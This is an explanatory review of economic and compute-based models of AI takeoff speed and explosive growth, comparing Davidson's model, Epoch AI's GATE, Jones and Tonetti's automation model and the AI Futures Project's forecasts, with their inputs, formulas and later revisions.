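The table shows the main inputs. The growth rates are continuous, so 22% means 0.22 log points a year.

| Input | Best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Judgement, using Cotra's biological comparisons |
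| Gap between 20% and 100% automation | 10,000-fold more effective compute | Judgement from weak evidence |
| World spending on AI compute after wake-up | Grows 22% a year | Judgement, guided by chip revenues and wartime munitions production |
| Share of that compute in the largest training run | Grows about 75% a year until it reaches a cap | Judgement |
| Hardware research spending after wake-up | Grows 17% a year | Judgement, guided by past expansions of research |
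| Software research spending after wake-up | Grows 25% a year | Judgement, guided by counts of authors |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Fitted to data on graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Data gave about 2.5, which Davidson halved |
| Substitution between tasks in the economy (rho) | −0.5 | Judgement from weak evidence |

### Fitted and judged inputs

Only the hardware returns are calculated directly from data. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divides the growth in compute per dollar for graphics chips, 28% a year, by the growth in cumulative research spending, 5.4%. For other periods and types of chip, this ratio is between 4.3 and 7.1.

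For software, he divided the 52% annual gain in image recognition by 20%, his estimate of how fast research inputs in computer vision had grown, to get about 2.5. He then halved this because, as Cotra had argued, image recognition probably improves faster than AI in general. Dividing by the 36% annual growth in inputs to language research instead would have given 1.4 without any halving. He considered anything from 0.8 to 5 possible.

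With software returns of 1.25, research by AI alone would accelerate slightly on fixed hardware. Davidson expected returns to fall as software improved, and compute for experiments might also run short. He thought a software-only acceleration was about 65% likely, and guessed that it would multiply AI's output per unit of compute by 100 to 1,000 before fading.

The gap between 20% and 100% automation has the least evidence behind it. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average, and if that relationship held for a brain ten times the size, the gap might be only 10- to 100-fold. The gap could exceed 100,000-fold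 if AI needs to be trained on tasks that take months instead of seconds. Davidson settled on 10,000-fold and considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

Substitution between tasks determines how much partial automation helps. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit the benefit. For a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between

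1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/rho)

With rho at −0.5, the upper limit is the cube of the lower one, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. Physical capital also limits output. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited human-level AI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, experimental compute takes the place of capital.

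### The median takeoff of three years

Davidson calculated that, without any help from AI, rising investment would increase effective compute about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later. At those rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. The full model adds delays that lengthen this to 12 years, but research and economic growth driven by AI then shorten it to five.

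Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from Davidson's ranges. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These runs were faster than the best-guess scenario partly because the median gap was smaller, about 2,000-fold. Davidson had excluded input combinations that implied AI would already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, and these often had large gaps. The median date for full automation was 2043.

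Davidson's own estimate had the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years. He thought AI capabilities might jump suddenly, which the model does not allow. He also expected delays in deploying AI and moving people to new work, which the model leaves out.

To see which inputs mattered most for the speed of takeoff, he changed each one from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value and left the others alone. In order of importance, they were:

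1. the training compute needed for full automation
2. the gap between 20% and 100% automation
3. how much research effort is lost when more people work in parallel
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how far the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

The two most important inputs are both judgements, and the hardware returns, the only input Davidson took directly from data, are not on the list. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input at a time cannot show how the inputs interact.

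When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and full automation moved earlier, to 2034. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a larger gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI becomes useful earlier and weaker systems have more time to help.

### Forecasts and outcomes

*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 retrospective, compares Davidson's inputs with trends Epoch AI has measured since. The table combines the retrospective's figures with others given earlier. All growth is per year, and Davidson's "after wake-up" figures are his continuous rates converted to yearly multiples.

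| Quantity | Forecast | 2020 to 2025 | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | Davidson: 3.3-fold after wake-up, later 1.6-fold | 4- to 5-fold, from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 | Fairly good |
| Spending on the largest run | Cotra: growth to about $200 billion, then 3%. Davidson: 2.6-fold after wake-up, later 1.2-fold | About 2.5-fold | Rough, as companies rarely publish costs |
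| Compute per dollar | Cotra: 1.3-fold. Davidson: 1.3-fold at first | 1.35- to 1.6-fold | Rough |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | Cotra: 1.3- to 1.4-fold. Davidson: 1.3-fold, or 1.4-fold after wake-up | About 3-fold | Very rough, as researchers infer it |
| Research staff | Davidson: software research spending grows 1.2-fold, or 1.3-fold after wake-up | 2- to 3-fold at leading companies | Poor: spending in the whole field against total staff at a few companies |
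| Capability | Davidson: 20% of all cognitive tasks automatable by 2038 (median) | 1% to 10% of AI research tasks automatable in late 2024 | Poor: a judgement, and about different tasks |

Compute per dollar came closest to the forecasts. Spending grew about as fast as Davidson had expected it to after wake-up, but the growth came much earlier. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the table of results on the model's website, gives a median wake-up date in 2036, and wake-up comes before the second half of 2026 in only a tenth of runs. By 2025, companies were already planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI within the year. Davidson had assumed that investment on this scale would not come until AI could do a noticeable share of the world's work.

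The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson assumed it would double every 2.5 years, which gives a fourfold gain over five years, while tripling every year gives a 243-fold gain. He knew his assumption was cautious, because most studies in specific areas of AI had already found doubling times of one to two years. He warned that faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

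Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* gives an expected rate of 2.5-fold and an actual rate of about 12-fold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, underestimating its growth accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall in Alexander's figures, measured on a logarithmic scale.

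That is a big "if", because much of the measured gain may have depended on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a gain of only about 9% a year to improvements that work equally well at any scale, less than Cotra forecast. Her forecast was clearly too low for a period when compute grew quickly, but it might be too high for a company whose hardware has stopped growing.

### The link from compute to capability

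Faster growth in inputs explains only part of why the model's dates were too late. *Takeoff speeds update* first puts the measured trends into Davidson's model and changes nothing else. In the update's version of the model, this moves the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

*Takeoff speeds update* then lowers the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. METR, which tests AI systems, had found that the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on AI research engineering tasks as human experts who worked for four hours. Partly on this basis, the update assumes that these models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausible range 1% to 10%). It estimates their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson's central scenario has a millionfold gap between 1% and 100% automation, so starting from 2.5% at 10^27, full automation would need about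 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That is 5,000 times less than his estimate of 10^36.

This change alone moves full automation to 2032, a larger shift than the faster trends cause. Both changes together move it to late 2028. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates about 2030 after allowing for a slowdown in spending and other uncertainties.

The 5,000-fold correction is less certain than the measured trends. No one can directly measure the share of research tasks that AI can automate, and a test with four-hour tasks leaves out much of what researchers do. The figure also concerns AI research, which Davidson assumed would be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. But the estimate of required compute is not very sensitive to the starting share. If the models could automate only 1% of research tasks, full automation would need about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, still 2,000 times less than Davidson thought.

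In *Takeoff speeds update*, full automation arrives about a decade earlier, but takeoff, measured from wake-up to full automation, shortens only from four years to between two and three. Its length depends mostly on the size of the gap and on how much AI speeds up research, and the new data provide little evidence about either.

### What the comparison can test

Cotra's forecasts cover the whole period from 2020 to 2025, but Davidson published in June 2023, so only the last two and a half years test his. The revised date of 2030 can't be tested against this period, because *Takeoff speeds update* uses inputs chosen after the data were available. It also makes new forecasts that later events can confirm or refute, namely that AI will be able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028.

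The feedback loop was too weak in these years to have much visible effect. If AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks, Davidson's formula with a rho of −0.5 implies that research output would rise by 3% to 8%. Even at 10% of tasks, the gain would be 11% to 37%. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold a year, so an effect of this size would be undetectable, and a model with no feedback could have matched the record equally well.

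The data provide a limited check on r, the returns to software research. Algorithmic efficiency grew more than three times as fast as Davidson expected, but this alone is no reason to raise an estimate of r, because research effort also grew more than three times as fast as he expected. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.3 from OpenAI's headcount divides efficiency growth of 1.1 log points a year by staff growth of 0.85. Davidson had expected 0.31 and 0.25 after wake-up, a ratio of 1.25. The close agreement is partly luck, since counting compute as well as staff lowers the 1.3 to 0.96.

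The record from 2020 to 2025 tests the other feedback parameters even less. Companies added staff and compute at the same time, so their overall progress doesn't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and compute stayed fixed. A system that automates a few percent of research tasks also doesn't show how much more compute it takes to automate the rest.

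## Three models of the whole economy

Simulations of a software intelligence explosion hold hardware fixed. But when AI raises output across the economy, there is more money to spend on chips and research, which lead to better AI. This economic feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if the returns to software research were below one. Davidson's 2023 model included a version of it, and three newer models examine it in more detail.

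The three models produce very different results. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 under default settings. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued the historical pattern of automation.

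### GATE: compute, automation and output

One of *GATE*'s three connected modules turns spending on AI into effective compute. The money can buy chips or pay for hardware and software research. Efficiency in both fields follows the Jones equation, with growth slowing as efficiency approaches a fixed limit. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware affects only new chips. Building chips faster costs disproportionately more.

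Another module uses effective compute to calculate what share of tasks AI can automate. By default, AI can do 10% of the economy's labour tasks at the start of 2025 and all of them at 10^36.5 FLOP. Once automation begins to rise, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks. Some compute goes into training, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks.

The remaining module calculates output by combining all the tasks in a CES function, then combining the result with ordinary capital in a Cobb-Douglas function. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

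| Input | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological comparisons |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Computing's share of world output, and a study of US automation from 1987 to 2017 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Long-run estimates for whole economies, 0.45 to 0.87 |
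| Returns to hardware research spending | 1.8 | Wide | Davidson's 5.2, reduced |
| Returns to software research spending | 0.44 | Wide | Erdil and colleagues' 1.25, reduced |
| Maximum further gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 10^8-fold | Rough arguments |
| Capital's exponent in output | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Capital's share of income |

Epoch AI calculated both returns by multiplying the underlying estimates by 0.35, because research labour grows by a smaller percentage than the budget that pays for it.

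In this model, AI speeds up research only by raising output, which pays for larger research budgets. Potlogea and Ho (2025) say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense cannot happen in the model, because AI does not carry out research itself.

The loop through the economy is still strong. If output doubles and spending on chips and research doubles with it, the extra research eventually brings 1.82 doublings of hardware efficiency and 0.44 doublings of software efficiency under the default returns. With the doubling of spending on chips, that makes 3.26 doublings of effective compute. Once AI does all the tasks, effective compute has an exponent of 0.65 in output and capital has the other 0.35, so output doubles another 0.65 × 3.26 + 0.35, or about 2.5, times. Growth keeps accelerating until the limits on chips and software slow it down.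 Output would still double about 2.2 times without any software progress, so the acceleration depends mainly on hardware and investment.

### What drives GATE's results

During automation, growth in *GATE* is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho find that it can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70%.

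The speed of automation depends mainly on how much compute it requires, especially the gap between the level where automation starts to rise and the level where it is complete. By default, this gap is about six orders of magnitude. Automating 30% of tasks requires a training run with about 5,000 times the effective compute of the largest run at the start of 2025, and the resulting AI must also be able to use far more compute when it runs.

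Substitution between tasks has less influence than Potlogea and Ho expected. Even when sigma is far below its default, a large acceleration usually still occurs in the first five years.

They also tested three other obstacles. Companies might capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors might be unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers might be unable to move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around full automation.

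The amount of investment is the least realistic result. In the default simulation, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project was $500 billion. Adding investor uncertainty and research benefits that investors don't capture reduces the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know of obstacles that the model omits. For example, the model lets digital workers do physical tasks without robots.

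Growth in 2027 depends on that early spending, so the default dates would be too early even if everything else in the model were right. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI regards the model's numbers as much less reliable than its general account of how automation, output and investment reinforce each other.

### Research sectors that help one another

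In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI does research directly in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Better software, for instance, provides more AI labour to design chips, and better chips can run more AI labour to improve software. Higher output also finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

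A simplified case with two sectors, using estimates from earlier studies and not the values in their simulation, shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does all software research, with returns of 0.8, and 5% of hardware research, with returns of 5. Research effort in each sector is a Cobb-Douglas function, so each doubling of AI labour raises hardware research effort by 0.05 doublings. The doubling then leads to:

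- 0.8 doublings of software efficiency
- 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, doublings of hardware efficiency

Together, the two gains increase AI labour by 1.05 doublings. This is more than one, so growth accelerates, although growth from software research alone would have faded. With more sectors, growth accelerates when the sum of f × r across sectors exceeds one, where f is the automated share of research in each sector and r is its returns.

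Because the returns to hardware research are high, automating a little of it can make a big difference, and in this example 4% is enough. AI would have to do 10% of hardware research if the returns to software research were 0.5, but less than 1% if they were 0.96, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's inputs. If AI also produced 5% of economic output, and spending on chips rose with output, the total would increase from 1.05 to 1.10.

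Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, a singularity occurs within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. These shares are hypothetical, not estimates of what AI does today.

They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the two-sector example, if research tasks are complements (with GATE's sigma of 0.61), a tenfold increase in AI labour on the same hardware tasks reduces AI's effective share of hardware research from 5% to 1.2% and the total from 1.05 to 0.86. Growth then slows unless AI takes over more of the hardware tasks.

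The required speed of automation follows from the upper limit on output in Davidson's 2023 model. In terms of sigma and the automated share of tasks, f, that limit is

1/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − sigma))

Research effort behaves in the same way. If AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the limit therefore grows by

x/(1 − sigma)

Suppose AI labour is growing by one log point, or 2.7-fold, a year. To maintain that pace in the example, AI must take over about 1.6% of the remaining hardware research tasks each year, or 2.8% if sigma is 0.3. The required share rises in proportion to the growth rate of AI labour, so an accelerating loop needs ever faster automation of hardware research.

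### How Jones and Tonetti infer past automation

Jones and Tonetti start from US growth records. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. Both cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do.

From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into a part equivalent to having more labour, which grew by 2.3% a year, and a part equivalent to having more capital, which fell by 1.0% a year. In their model, automation can produce this pattern by concentrating workers on fewer tasks and spreading machines over more of them. Their equation for the labour part is roughly

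labour-augmenting growth = baseline growth + x/(1 − sigma)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and all productivity growth that favours neither machines nor people. The growth records do not show x, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

With sigma at 0.3, estimated baseline growth was about −0.1% a year. This implies an x of about 1.7%, so machines took over roughly one in sixty of the remaining human tasks each year. Total factor productivity growth equals baseline growth plus 0.35 (capital's share of income) times the difference between the rates at which machines and people improved, so machines must have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people. Across all the sectors studied, the difference was at least three points.

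The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this by arguing that machines often do well at tasks that people find hard. If the assumption is wrong, automation contributed less to past growth than they estimate.

They also calculate that if machines had continued to improve but had never taken over any new tasks after 1950, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower. These numbers are preliminary. A January 2026 version put the gap between machines and other sources of growth at five points or more, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

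### Why the remaining tasks slow growth

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research that improves both machines and people, and let machines take over research tasks too. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth therefore rises for at least 50 years in both of their scenarios.

If AI continues the pattern of US private business, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075. In the other scenario, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where total factor productivity grew 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, after the last human tasks have been automated.

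The delay comes from "weak links", the scarce tasks that hold back output when sigma is below one. Computers currently receive about 3% of US private business income. If sigma is 0.3, an unlimited supply of everything computers now do would raise output by only about 1.3%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers can invert matrices almost instantly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

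The history of computing partly supports this. Computing power has grown enormously and become far cheaper, yet the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers easily replaced other inputs, their share should have risen. But past computers could not learn to do most of the tasks done alongside them, so their falling share is much better evidence of how the economy responds to more of the same computing than of how it would respond to AI that keeps taking over new tasks.

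*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links. That cannot be the whole explanation, because tasks are also complements in GATE. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts more emphasis on timing. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by then.

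### The same equation at different speeds

All three models use history, but they take different things from it.

| Model | Main historical inputs | Main assumption about the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Returns to research, compute costs, substitution in whole economies | Enough compute automates every task | 23% growth in 2027 by default |
| Davidson and colleagues | Trends in AI progress | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Singularity within six years |
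| Jones and Tonetti | US productivity, income shares and automated tasks | Automation follows US business or the computer industry | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks explains part of the difference. GATE's default of 0.61 comes from estimates for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the mean estimate favoured in one meta-analysis. They point out that studies of substitution between capital and labour measure how firms respond when they can also automate new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is between fixed tasks. By that argument, GATE's value is probably too high. The two parameters differ slightly because GATE treats ordinary capital separately from the tasks, but they have the same role in the equation for the limit on output.

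The table shows that limit as a multiple of output with no automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Limit if sigma is 0.3 | Limit if sigma is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 27 | 345 |
| 99% | 720 | About 119,000 |

Large differences appear only when automation is nearly complete, and before then the pace of automation matters more. In GATE's default simulation, growth passes 20% at about 30% automation and is 23% in 2027, so AI probably automates a fifth of all tasks within two or three years. That is between 8% and 13% of the remaining human tasks each year, or five to seven times Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7%.

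At GATE's pace of automation, the limit on output grows by 21% to 32% a year with GATE's sigma of 0.61, and by 12% to 18% with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. At the historical pace, it grows by 4.3% and 2.4% respectively. Lowering sigma therefore cuts growth by less than half, while slowing automation to the historical pace cuts it by about 80% or more.

The historical record also limits how far a modeller can change sigma without changing x. Labour-augmenting growth of 2.3% constrains the ratio x/(1 − sigma) but does not determine x or sigma separately. If sigma were 0.61 and machines had taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, baseline growth would have been about −2% a year, meaning that people had become steadily worse at their work or that something else had held productivity back. It would be more plausible that automation had been slower, at about 1% a year. A higher sigma would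 then imply the same past growth, and faster future growth only if AI sped up automation.

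## The AI Futures Project's model and its use of judgement

Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from decades of US data. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, relies much more on judgement. Its forecasters define levels of AI ability and estimate how long AI would take to get from each level to the next. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

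### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. This AI does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does all of AI research at that level. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every cognitive task.

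For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years a fixed human staff would need to cross it without AI help. They then estimated by what factor AI would speed up research at the start and end of the gap. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Milestone | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
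| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The speed-up rises exponentially across each gap. If it goes from m1 to m2 while the AIs do H years' worth of human research, the calendar time is

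H × (1 − m1/m2) / [m1 × ln(m2/m1)]

For the second gap, the time is 19 × 0.9 / (25 × 2.3), or 0.3 years. At the median values, 118 years of human research take just under a year. If every speed-up were half as large, the same research would take twice as long.

The four years for the first gap come from weighing several cases, such as whether the missing skills would need new training environments or new science. For the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a version of r that counts doublings of research speed instead of algorithmic efficiency. They guessed that humans would need ten years of research to automate the company's median researcher and five more to match its best one. Those five years add 0.58 doublings to cumulative effort. A small survey suggested that the best researcher would make progress about five times as fast as the median one, which is 2.3 doublings of research speed.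 Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

The second gap is twice as large, so it takes twice as many doublings of effort, or 19 years. If the guess had been ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3, the gap would take 60 human years, and the calendar time would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 years.

The speed-ups also depend on small surveys. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed separate sources of faster progress and multiplied them to get 417, which they rejected as too high. A chain of hypothetical cases gave 26, and the five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden also used gave 24, so Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25. The last two estimates share a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, so their close agreement is weaker support for 25 than it seems. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

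Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff, with combined medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying that their forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### Coding, experiments and research taste

In the same month, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a single simulation of the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The newest version appeared in the summer of 2026 with the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

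At each step, effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The simulation divides human and AI labour among the tasks, which are strong complements (sigma is about one-third). By default, it counts 100 times as much coding labour as only ten times as much, to allow for duplicated work.

Coding labour and experimental compute then enter a CES function with a rho of about −0.15, which gives the output of experiments and puts a ceiling on what coding alone can add. The simulation multiplies this output by research taste:

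research effort = research taste × output of experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with twice the taste gets twice as much progress from the same experiments. Research effort raises software efficiency according to the Jones equation. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

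Once AI does all the research, this can produce what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste keeps accelerating progress with no additional coding or compute. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, progress accelerates when m is above beta. Each doubling of research speed then takes

2^(beta/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for beta, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The older forecast had each doubling taking about 30% less time. The group attributes most of the difference to a slower estimate of how AI's taste improves.

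### What comes from data

The group says that only some inputs have an empirical basis and the rest are guesses. Even the measured inputs usually include an adjustment.

| Input | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute and research staff | A yearly schedule, unchanged since December 2025 | Past trends, with a judged slowdown |
| Present speed-up of coding from AI | 2 (Kokotajlo) | Staff surveys, a METR study and judgement |
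| Doubling time of that speed-up, less one | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Anthropic staff surveys, lengthened by judgement |
| Growth in the leading company's revenue | 5- to 7-fold a year | Anthropic's tenfold growth, lowered by judgement |
| Substitution between coding labour and experimental compute (rho) | −0.15 | Estimates of how researchers would fare with much more or less of either |
| Taste of the top researcher relative to the median | 4 (Lifland) | Judgement, informed by small surveys and an unpublished evaluation |
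| Rate at which AI's taste improves (slope) | 2.3 (Lifland), 2.69 (Halstead), 3 (Kokotajlo) | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures, and judgement |

Historical data could not supply the last estimate, which is for superhuman AI, because until very recently every researcher whose choices anyone could study was human. Surveys about the best and median employees have the same limit. The AI Futures Project instead looked at how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance in other skills, and assumed that taste would keep improving at a similar rate beyond that point. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a 2.3-fold compute saving over the best of a few experts, which is only just in the superhuman range.

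The simulation measures taste in standard deviations. In the December 2025 version, a top researcher was 3.1 standard deviations above the median and got 3.7 times as much from each experiment. Extending the same relationship to nine standard deviations gives a factor of about 45. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, said he had no idea whether this would hold. Lifland replied that the model has an upper limit on taste, which slows the growth somewhat, and that a survey of 12 people supported the relationship within the human range. There is no data on taste above the human range, the range that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

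Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in April 2025 that taste could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans. They saw no sign of returns levelling off among top researchers, and thought it unlikely that human brains were near the limit. Both are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they give little basis for choosing between 10-fold and 1,000-fold.

### Criticism of the time-horizon curve

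The early models forecast coding ability by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In one version of the AI 2027 model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the modelled horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

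A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 objected that neither the data nor the group's arguments justified this curve, and that the simulation included no uncertainty about the 10%. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

Lifland had already revised the model on 7 May 2025 after other feedback, which made his forecasts noticeably but not greatly later, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. He accepted some of the physicist's points, agreed to remove one argument for the curve and allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. But the group still expects growth faster than exponential. It argues that if an AI can eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date. This argument supports some accelerating curve, but not any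 particular rate.

Rebuilding the model in December 2025 exposed larger problems. With Lifland's median values, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group traces the five years to these changes:

- about two years from a smaller speed-up of research before the superhuman coder arrives
- about one year from including experimental compute, which the old model had left out
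- about one year from slower expected growth in compute and staff
- about one year from new parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons

The old model implicitly set beta to zero, so doubling research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also contained a programming error in its estimate of the speed-up between present AI and the superhuman coder. The group concluded that fixing the model had changed its forecasts more than the new evidence had.

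Kwa raised a further objection in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and changing one, which controls how quickly horizon doublings shorten, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that time horizons were well enough defined to determine that parameter's value. His own model has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of taste. It predicts 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

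He also asked Lifland why the model did not simply use a Cobb-Douglas function, since its range for rho included zero. Lifland answered that unlimited compute with a fixed amount of labour would then produce unlimited progress, which he found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, and added that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10- to 100-fold in the period before full automation, so the choice has little effect on his results.

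### The 2026 revisions

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's results for newer models, which continued a fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

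In the summer the AI Futures Project began to rely less on time horizons. It accepted that no one knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The forecasters now combine three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers work). They give uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo starts from an uplift of 2, with a doubling time of five months, and expects an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, it would reach 19 in spring 2028. The table shows the results of changing one of his estimates at a time.

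| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Present uplift of 4, as Anthropic staff reported | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |

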